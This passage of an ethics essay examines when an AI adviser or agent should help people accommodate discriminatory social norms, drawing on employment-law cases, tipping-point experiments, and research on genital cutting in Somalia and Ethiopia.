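The woman who keeps quiet at the firm is more like the parents. She is the one who gives up the raise and avoids the penalty, and she can change her mind next year. When a manager decides for her, he may benefit at her expense, and she may never find out that he made a decision.

According to the case materials in Open Casebook, the battery maker Johnson Controls warned women in 1977 that lead is dangerous to a fetus, asked them to sign a statement that they understood the risk, and left the choice of job to them. In 1982 it barred all women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. One employee, Mary Craig, chose sterilisation to keep her job. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the exclusion was unlawful sex discrimination. The danger came from lead, not from other people's opinions, but both policies rested on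 the same concern, and only the later one took the decision away from the women.

A manager who keeps a woman away from a hostile client might say he is protecting her. If that is his reason, he can tell her about the client and ask whether she wants to work with them. If he doesn't want to ask because she might say yes, he probably has some other reason for keeping her away.

### Parents, agents and delegates

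Parents often have to decide for a child who would be the one penalised. Suppose a seven-year-old boy wants to wear a dress to school, and his parents expect the other children to tease him. Sending him in trousers makes him follow a norm they may think silly, but he would also be the one teased if he wore the dress, and he is too young to judge how bad that might be, so they have to weigh the two for him. Their decision is close to that of someone weighing a sanction they would face themselves, as long as the parents consider his interests and not their own embarrassment. They could also speak to his teacher first, or let him try the dress at a friend's party. As he gets older, his own view should count for more, until all they can properly do is warn him.

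The Florida court also claimed to be acting for a child, but it used the power of the state and put the burden on the mother, who lost custody. Nothing in the Supreme Court's reasoning would have counted against her if she had decided to move to a friendlier town to spare Melanie the taunts.

Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to shortlist only men for a project because the client wants men. The assistant didn't choose the rule, and neither, in a sense, did the manager. American law doesn't accept that excuse from staffing firms, which hire workers and place them with clients. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1997), a client's discriminatory requirement is "no defense". In one example, a firm agrees to send only white nurses to a patient who asks for them. The firm breaks the law, but the patient doesn't, because she employs too few people for the law to apply to her.

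The EEOC still brings such cases. According to the EEOC (2026), a client of the staffing agency WorkSmart said it would accept only male labourers, and the agency complied by not referring qualified women. WorkSmart agreed in July 2026 to pay $150,000 to settle the case, though it denied wrongdoing in a statement to HR Dive, a trade publication. These rules cover firms, not software, but a firm could hardly escape them by having software make the assignments.

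Whether an assistant should follow an instruction depends partly on whether the person giving it will bear the burden. If the woman at the firm tells an assistant to take the salary request out of her email, it should do so, perhaps after mentioning what she might lose. Her manager could have the same sentence removed by telling the assistant to delete salary requests from women's emails before they reach the personnel department. Because the task is the same in both cases, the assistant has to consider who will bear the burden and whether that person has agreed to it.

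Delegation is harder, because people rarely say how much they are delegating. A woman who asks an AI agent to negotiate her salary has authorised it to make choices for her, including cautious ones. If she has said that she can't afford to lose the offer, the agent may reasonably ask for less where it expects backlash. But she probably hasn't agreed to let it ask for less simply because she is a woman, as happened in the salary audits. The agent should get her consent before it gives anything up to avoid a penalty. If it can't reach her in time, it should follow the priorities she has stated.

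The same applies when a woman asks a job-matching service to find the firms where she would do best. If the service silently drops every firm with a reputation for hostility to women, it rules those firms out for her when it could have warned her about them. She might have a friend at one of them, or be willing to take the risk.

### The staffing example

A system that decides which salespeople a company sends to its clients might learn that some clients buy less from women, and that forecast could well be accurate. *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with an online travel agency in Africa whose sales agents chatted with customers in writing. Every day the researchers randomly gave agents male or female names, which the customers could see but the agents could not. When agents had male names, 7.6% of customers bought something.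 Female names cut this by 3.8 percentage points, or half. Customers also took longer to reply to agents with female names, though they didn't haggle with them or harass them more.

According to J-PAL's *Online Customer Discrimination against Female Workers in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a summary by a network of development researchers, the results cover 2,655 conversations but only six agents, all women. They don't show how much less a business client would buy from a woman it met in person. In a separate comparison, Kelley and colleagues found that the agency's men and women sold about equally well under their usual conditions. They infer that the women would have outsold the men if customers had treated them alike. A system that learns from sales records alone would therefore underrate the women's skill, even if it predicted their sales correctly.

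Suppose the company must send either Ana or Ben to a new client and pays a 5% commission on sales. Ana would make $120,000 in sales to an unprejudiced client, and Ben would make $100,000. This client will buy only half as much from a woman, so Ana would make $60,000. The system compares $100,000 with $60,000 and sends Ben. These numbers are invented, but assume they are exactly right within the example.

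The assignment is still wrong. Ana is the better salesperson, and she loses at least 3,000 dollars in commission, along with the experience, because of a prejudice she doesn't share and didn't agree to accommodate. Adding her loss to the system's calculation would not change the assignment, since the 40,000 dollars in extra sales would outweigh it. Her complaint is that the company has made her bear a loss because of the client's attitude, and a larger gain for the company doesn't answer that complaint. In the United States the assignment would probably also be illegal, because the company can still carry on its business if it sells less to one client.

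The zero-sanction test misses this problem. If a tester sets the client's prejudice to zero, the system compares $120,000 with $100,000 and sends Ana. It passes because it applies no hidden penalty to women. A better test keeps the client's prejudice and changes Ana's sex. A man with her skill would sell $120,000 worth and get the assignment, so Ana's sex decided the outcome. The justices reasoned in much the same way in *Palmore* when they observed that the outcome would have been different if the mother had married an equally respectable white man. This test is only for decisions about other people, because advice to Ana herself might properly change with her sex.

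The planner has several alternatives:

| What the planner can do | Expected sales in dollars | Who bears the cost of the prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ben because of the client's prejudice | 100,000 | Largely Ana, who loses the assignment |
| Send Ana on the usual commission | 60,000 | The company, and Ana, who earns 3,000 instead of 6,000 |
| Send Ana and pay commission on 120,000 | 60,000 | The company |
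| Give Ana the account, with all staff writing under the company's name | Up to 120,000 | Nobody, if the client can't tell who is writing |
| Send Ana and tell the client that the company assigns staff by skill | Between 0 and 120,000 | The company, if the client leaves |

Hiding names works only for business done in writing, and the company should hide everyone's name so that women aren't the only ones who have to disguise themselves. The company could also send Ana with Ben as her assistant, though the client might then talk only to Ben. If Ana hears about the client and would rather not go, she should be able to take another assignment that pays as much. Her manager should not press her to refuse, and if she accepts, low sales to this client should not count against her.

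The choice is hardest for a small company that would fail without this client. If it failed, Ana would lose her job too, and she might herself prefer that Ben go. The company's position would resemble that of the kidnapped child's parents, and giving in could be excusable. But few companies depend that much on one client, and a planner that treats every lost sale as an emergency will always send Ben.

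The better alternatives all let the system keep its information about the client. The designers could have it choose the salesperson by skill, ignoring the client's prejudice, and only then use the forecast to prepare Ana, set her commission and alert a human manager. If the client asks for a man anyway, the manager can follow an example in the EEOC guidance, in which a client demands that a staffing firm replace a computer specialist because he has AIDS. The firm tells the client that this would be illegal. When the client insists, the firm withdraws the specialist, offers him other work at the same pay, and refuses to send a replacement.

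## Whether compliance sustains the norm

The woman at the firm can keep quiet about pay without deciding anything for anyone else, but her silence may make it harder for the next woman to ask. How much harder depends on how many other women keep quiet and how many of them get the same advice.

### How compliance raises the penalty

People learn a norm partly by watching what others do. When no woman at the firm asks for more pay, a new recruit may infer that people think women ought not to. Her managers can infer the same. A request then stands out, and a manager who resents it can expect his colleagues to agree with him. If half the women asked every year, a request would be unremarkable, and the managers could hardly pass over everyone who made one.

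People who comply with a norm they dislike may also punish others for breaking it. *Modelling social norms*, a review of mathematical models, lists this punishment among the mechanisms that keep such norms stable. For example, a woman who thinks the firm's rule is nonsense might call a colleague pushy to show that she isn't.

Compliance does less to sustain a norm when few people can see it. If women discuss pay with their managers in private, their colleagues can't tell whether a woman kept quiet or asked and got nothing, so only the manager learns anything from her silence. By contrast, everyone in the street can see whether a woman is wearing a veil.

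### A model of mass advice

To illustrate the feedback, suppose each member of a large group gets a payoff of 3 from defying a norm, before any sanction, and 0 from complying. The sanction reduces a defier's payoff by 10 × *c*, where *c* is the share of the group who comply.

value of defying = 3 − 10*c*

| Share who defy | Cost of the sanction | Value of defying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −7 |
| 20% | 8 | −5 |
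| 60% | 4 | −1 |
| 70% | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | +3 |

When everyone complies, anyone who defies alone loses 7, so each person does best to comply. Yet everyone would be better off by 3 if everyone defied. Defying becomes the better choice for each person once more than 70% of the group defies.

If an adviser reaches 20% of the group and tells them all to defy the norm while everyone else complies, each of its users loses 5, so the advice is reckless however bad the norm is. An adviser that reaches 75% of the group can make each user better off by 0.5 with the same advice, but only if nearly all of them follow it. If a tenth ignore it, only 67.5% of the group defies, and each defier loses 0.25.

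Correct advice can also entrench the norm. Suppose 60% of the group is already defying, perhaps because people underestimated the sanction. Each of them is losing 1 by defying, and an adviser who tells them so is right. Defiance would pay if slightly more than another 10% of the group joined them. If they all follow the advice and go back to complying, they lose their chance to be rid of the norm, because the next person to defy alone will lose 7.

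The model assumes that everyone gains and loses the same amounts, that only people who comply impose sanctions, and that they lose nothing by punishing. It also assumes that everyone acts at once and that the group is too large for one person to change the shares. At the firm, managers do much of the punishing, so more requests would make asking safer only if they led the managers to give up or change their minds. The model doesn't fit at all for the girl whose brother has talked of killing lesbians, because he could hurt her no matter how many other girls came out.

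In reality, people gain different amounts from defying a norm, and small differences can matter a lot. A person's *threshold* is the share of others who must defy the norm before she is willing to. Suppose ten women would gain 10.5, 9.5, and so on down to 1.5 from asking for a raise. Asking costs 10 multiplied by the share who haven't yet asked. The woman who gains 10.5 asks first, because her gain exceeds the cost of 10. That lowers the cost to 9, so the woman who gains 9.5 asks too, and so on until all ten have asked.

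Suppose an adviser tells the second woman that asking will cost her 10, when it will really cost her 9. She keeps quiet. The third woman gains only 8.5 and still faces a cost of 9, so she keeps quiet too, as do the other seven. If the adviser had given the true cost, the second woman would have asked and the rule would have collapsed.

### Norms that persist in the laboratory

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested a threshold model on 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, mostly of 20. In every period each student met a random partner, and both picked blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Partners who picked different colours each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group who had picked the other colour. The first students to abandon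 blue therefore paid the most. Once blue had become the norm, the rewards changed for one student after another, until everyone would earn more from green.

The researchers worked out a *tipping threshold* for each group. This is the share who must abandon blue before it pays others to follow, even if they don't expect to influence anyone:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5(*b*/*p*)

Here *b* is the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour, and *p* is the largest possible penalty. The model predicted that groups would switch to green if their threshold was below about 35%, and would usually stay with blue if it was higher.

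With a threshold of 43%, none of six groups switched, although everyone would have gained. All six groups with a threshold of 30% switched, as did five of the six with a threshold of 23%. In six other groups, the students set the penalties themselves, so high that the threshold averaged 40%, and only one group switched. Students were especially likely to raise the penalty after a mismatch had cost them a lot of money. The model was right about 23 of these 24 groups. Andreoni and colleagues had estimated some of its parameters from the same results, but the model still predicted well when they estimated those parameters from half the conditions and tested it on the other half.

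In the invented example, the ratio of reward to penalty is 3 to 10. Under the laboratory rules, that ratio would put the threshold at 35%, but in the example it is 70%. The laboratory threshold is lower because students who stayed with blue were also penalised when they met someone who had picked green. A norm is easier to replace when people enforce its replacement too. Nobody at the firm penalises a woman for not asking for money, so more women would have to ask before asking became safe.

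Most students who started a change would have earned more if everyone had picked blue throughout, even in groups that switched. These students tended to like risk and dislike conforming. An adviser that urges its ordinary users to go first is therefore asking them to do something that usually costs money, and that they may be less inclined to do than the people who volunteer.

Students in a laboratory can read their payoffs in the instructions. Leibo and colleagues think people mostly follow norms automatically, so they would expect a threshold calculated from payoffs to be less reliable outside the laboratory. A woman might stay quiet for years after asking had become safe, simply because that is what women at the firm do.

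### Half-measures

An adviser who looks for a way to defy a norm with a smaller social penalty will often find a half-measure, such as asking for a raise apologetically. If many women did this, it might weaken the norm, or the half-measure might become a norm itself.

Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, worked out when each of these happens. In their model, the value of an option is its value if nobody else cared, minus the pressure from people who have chosen something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any pressure keeping quiet is worth 0 to each woman, asking apologetically 4, and asking plainly 6. If everyone else keeps quiet, their disapproval subtracts 3 from asking apologetically and 8 from asking plainly. Asking apologetically is then worth 1 and asking plainly −2, so women start asking apologetically.

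Once all the women apologise, the result depends on how strongly they disapprove of plain requests. If their disapproval lowers a woman's payoff from asking plainly by 1, she gets 5, which is more than the 4 she gets by apologising. The women then switch to plain requests, and apologising has been a step towards them. If their disapproval lowers her payoff by 3, she gets only 3, and the women at the firm keep apologising.

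Gulesci and colleagues applied the model to female genital cutting in Somalia, where 98% of women have been cut. Over several decades, a less invasive form called Sunna has largely replaced infibulation, the most harmful form, in which the cutter also narrows the vaginal opening. In *Changing Harmful Norms*, a talk about this and related research, co-author La Ferrara (2025) reported that in the model fitted to survey data from Somalia, the change seemed to stop at Sunna instead of continuing to no cutting at all. But when the researchers simulated a policy that moved 10% of people from Sunna to not cutting, not cutting then became the norm in the model.

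So few Somali girls remain uncut that the simulation extrapolates far beyond the observed data, and the statistical tests had at most 60 observations. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a milder version of a norm is disappearing. It doesn't justify withholding a half-measure from somebody who needs one, because sunna does less damage than infibulation and an apologetic request may get a woman her raise.

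### Little on complicity

Cosmetic surgeons can help a patient and strengthen a norm with the same operation. *Are Cosmetic Surgeons Complicit in Promoting Suspect Norms of Beauty?* (Amadio, 2010) discusses a 2000 chapter in which the philosopher Margaret Olivia Little examines their position. Little calls a norm suspect if its content is "steeped in injustice". Her examples include the "Barbie doll" ideal of a woman's body and the preference for white features that leads some Black patients to seek surgery.

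Little says that anyone who "endorses, promotes, or unduly benefits from" suspect norms is complicit. Endorsing a norm is close to expressing approval of it, and promoting it is close to sustaining it. Benefit is a further consideration, because a company that sold women lessons in how to seem less pushy would profit from their managers' prejudice even if it condemned that prejudice and every lesson worked.

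The surgeon has a duty to relieve suffering, whatever caused it, and the patient's suffering may be real. But each operation can make the norm look more normal. Doctors' standing adds to this effect, as does the hospital setting, where changing someone's looks can resemble treating an illness. Little thinks a surgeon who cares only about relieving suffering can still be complicit.

Her ideal surgeon will occasionally operate when there seems to be no other way out of true suffering. But this surgeon doesn't suggest or promote suspect operations, helps patients explore other options, and speaks out against the pressures on women.

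Amadio accepts that surgeons should present all the options fairly, including no surgery, but finds it unrealistic to require them to campaign against part of their own profession. He suggests they could promote acceptance of a wider range of normal appearance without turning patients away. He adds that Little's argument doesn't cover every operation. A man who wants his protruding ears fixed is responding to social pressure, but that pressure doesn't discriminate against a historically stigmatised group. Amadio also objects, following Ravelingien and colleagues, that respecting patients' autonomy means holding them jointly responsible with their doctors.

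Speaking out probably doesn't cancel the effect of operating, either. Widdows argues in *The Neglected Harms of Beauty* that as more people take up beauty practices, the minimum standard rises for everyone, including people who never take part. She concedes that this harm is hard to document, because researchers can find correlations but can't trace it to particular operations. If she is right, a surgeon who operates adds to the pressure on other women, even if he or she also criticises beauty standards.

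Refusing the patient also harms her. Laimann (2015), in *Should we Prohibit Breast Implants?*, argues that a society that maintains a harmful and discriminatory norm must try to end it, but must also address the harm it does in the meantime. The philosopher Clare Chambers has proposed banning breast implants to undermine the norm behind them, but Laimann objects that the norm could easily outlast the ban by years or decades. Women would then be judged by it for much of their lives without being able to get surgery that might have helped them. Laimann would rather compensate women for the disadvantages they suffer if they decide against surgery. A firm, unlike a chatbot, could do something similar by restoring pay and projects to women who lost them for asking.

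Little's conditions suit an adviser better than a surgeon in one respect, because an adviser can criticise the norm in the same conversation, before the woman decides. But Little's surgeon helps a patient conform only occasionally, after exploring other options with her, while a chatbot may recommend silence to thousands of women a day without asking any of them what else they have tried.

### Doctors and genital cutting

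The same dispute is sharper when parents ask a doctor or nurse to cut their daughter. The World Health Organization opposes health workers performing any form of female genital cutting. It argues that cutting has no health benefits, that doing it breaches medical ethics, and that a health worker's involvement can make the practice look medically sound and so help it continue. Ethiopia made cutting a crime in 2004, and its health ministry banned it in health facilities in 2017, as Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does it matter what others think?*

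The case for harm reduction starts from the fact that many parents will have their daughters cut whatever doctors do. A trained nurse with clean instruments would cause fewer infections and less bleeding than a traditional cutter, and might persuade the family to accept something milder. In 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics suggested that the law might let doctors offer a ritual nick to keep families from seeking something worse. It withdrew the suggestion about a month later, after strong criticism.

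Whether harm reduction works depends on what would have happened to the girl otherwise, and on whether the doctor's help prolongs the practice. The Somali research partly supports the World Health Organization's fear, because the milder form seems to have become a norm of its own there. But that research concerns the kind of cut, not who performs it.

A stronger reason for doctors to refuse is that the girl hasn't chosen to be cut. A woman who wants cosmetic surgery, or who keeps quiet about her pay, accepts the burden of a norm herself, but a doctor who cuts an eight-year-old imposes it on the girl's body for life. The doctor carries out the norm even if the instruments are clean and the operation does nothing to sustain it. An AI adviser shouldn't help a parent find someone to do it either, though it can explain the dangers and the law. If the girl has already been cut and is bleeding,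 it should tell the parent to get her to a hospital and leave everything else for later.

### What an adviser owes to people who are not its users

A friend who tells one woman to keep quiet has little effect on a norm, but a chatbot that gives the same answer to every woman who asks is closer to an employer setting a policy. The result affects the other women at the firm, whether or not they use the chatbot.

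In the invented example, her interests can conflict with the group's. Suppose the group is the firm's 20 women, and asking costs 10 multiplied by the share of them who keep quiet. Each woman who asks then lowers the cost by 0.5 for every other woman who asks. If she joins ten others who are asking, nine women stay quiet, so she gains 3 but bears a cost of 4.5, a net loss of 1.5. Her asking also saves the ten others a total of 5, so advising her to keep quiet would benefit her at the group's expense.

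Such a conflict arises when between 7 and 12 other women are asking. With fewer than 7, she loses more by asking than the others save, so even an adviser who cared equally about all 20 would not want her to ask, unless her example was likely to lead others to ask. With 14 or more, she also benefits from asking. So warning a woman who would be the only one to ask does the others little harm, but the same warning matters much more at a firm where the norm is already weakening.

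Even where her interests conflict with the other women's, the adviser shouldn't steer her into a loss for their benefit. She came for help with her own decision, and an adviser that understated the risk to get her to ask would be risking her money for a cause she hadn't agreed to support. It can tell her the truth about both effects: "You'll probably lose something by asking, but it would make it easier for the other women who are asking." She may care about them enough to accept the loss, in which case the adviser should count their gain as part of what she wants.

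A developer could go further and use its reach to try to end bad norms by telling all its users to defy them at once. In the example this works at 75%, but if the developer overestimated its reach or its users' obedience, those users would all be worse off. It would also be deciding for whole societies which norms should go, and people disagree about that.

People who don't use the adviser still have some claims on it. They can't reasonably object when it helps a user avoid a serious penalty, but they can if it exaggerates the penalty, since the example of the ten women shows how one exaggeration can keep many other people quiet. They can also object if it recommends silence out of habit when asking later, or with colleagues, would have served the user just as well. When two options are about equally good for the user, the adviser has reason to mention first the one that leaves other people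 better off.

### Hidden support and joint action

An adviser avoids much of the conflict if it can make defying the norm safer before anyone has to do it. It might tell people that others privately agree with them, as researchers did in Saudi Arabia, or help them act together.

Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020), in *'Everybody's Doing It'*, found in a laboratory experiment that uncertainty about other people's preferences was crucial to the persistence of bad norms, and that strong social pressure also helped them last. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, groups of students with a threshold of 43% never switched to green, even though they knew that preferences were shifting towards it and how fast. When the researchers polled such groups on which colour they preferred, five of six switched. Four of six switched after learning which colour most people in other groups had preferred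 at each stage.

Faster news of what others were *choosing* had much less effect. Only one of six groups switched, and students in the other five made fewer attempts to start a change, probably because they quickly learned that most people were still picking blue. Telling a woman that hardly anyone at her firm asks for more money may discourage her in the same way. An adviser with good evidence that most of her colleagues wish they could ask should tell her that too.

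*Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, by Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues, reports a trial in Somalia that tested both information and joint action on infibulation. At meetings in 141 communities, people voted anonymously on whether to abolish infibulation and guessed how the others had voted. On average, they overestimated support for the practice. In some communities, chosen at random, the researchers announced the result. In others, they asked people to show publicly whether they favoured abolition. In some they did both, and in the rest the meeting ended without either.

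Correcting people's beliefs had reduced infibulation by 39% two years later. At first, Sunna cutting mostly replaced it, but more parents also planned to leave their younger daughters uncut. According to La Ferrara, 3.6% of daughters in the comparison communities were uncut and had parents with no plans to cut them, and announcing the vote raised that share by 3.2 percentage points.

Public declarations had no such effect on average. They reduced infibulation only where people already expected high support for abolition. In those communities, 2.1% of daughters underwent infibulation after public declarations, compared with 4.9% in the comparison group. Where people expected less support, the figures were 5.4% and 3.8%, so the declarations may have increased infibulation, though that difference could be due to chance. Announcing the vote and then holding declarations worked no better than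 announcing the vote alone.

Telling people what others privately think can't end a norm that people really support. A pilot study in Somalia found high support for Sunna, so the researchers worked on infibulation instead. The information also doesn't always convince people. In Ethiopia, Gichohi and colleagues found that parents overestimated local support for genital cutting, and that about a quarter of the parents who opposed it and had uncut daughters still planned to cut at least one. About 2.5 years later, interviewers told randomly chosen parents how many people in a nearby community opposed it. This had no detectable effect on parents' beliefs about their own community or on their own attitudes. The share of fathers who planned to cut a daughter fell by 8 percentage points, but mothers' plans didn't change, and the result for fathers was weaker under stricter statistical tests.

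A chatbot's message is more like the Ethiopian interview than the Somali meeting. The woman hears privately about people she can't see, and her colleagues don't know she has been told. In the Somali meetings, everyone learned the result together and knew the others had too. The adviser could suggest that she ask for an anonymous staff survey with published results, which would come closer to the Somali meetings.

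The Ethiopian researchers gave the information only to parents who would find it more encouraging than they expected, to avoid accidentally promoting cutting. That is sensible in an experiment, but an adviser that reported other people's views only when they favoured change would mislead its users. If most of the woman's colleagues do support the rule, she needs to know that before she asks.

Joint action can remove the penalty for going first. In the example with 20 women, each could promise to ask for a raise only if at least 15 of them promise the same. If 15 sign, they all ask and each gains 0.5. If only nine sign, nobody asks and nobody loses anything, as long as the list stays secret. An adviser can explain how such a pledge works and help a woman draft one. It shouldn't approach her colleagues for her, even if they have told it they would sign, because they said so in confidence.

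None of this would help the girl much, because her danger comes from one man. An adviser could help her work out whether an aunt or a teacher might restrain him or give her somewhere else to live, without asking her to come out to them first.
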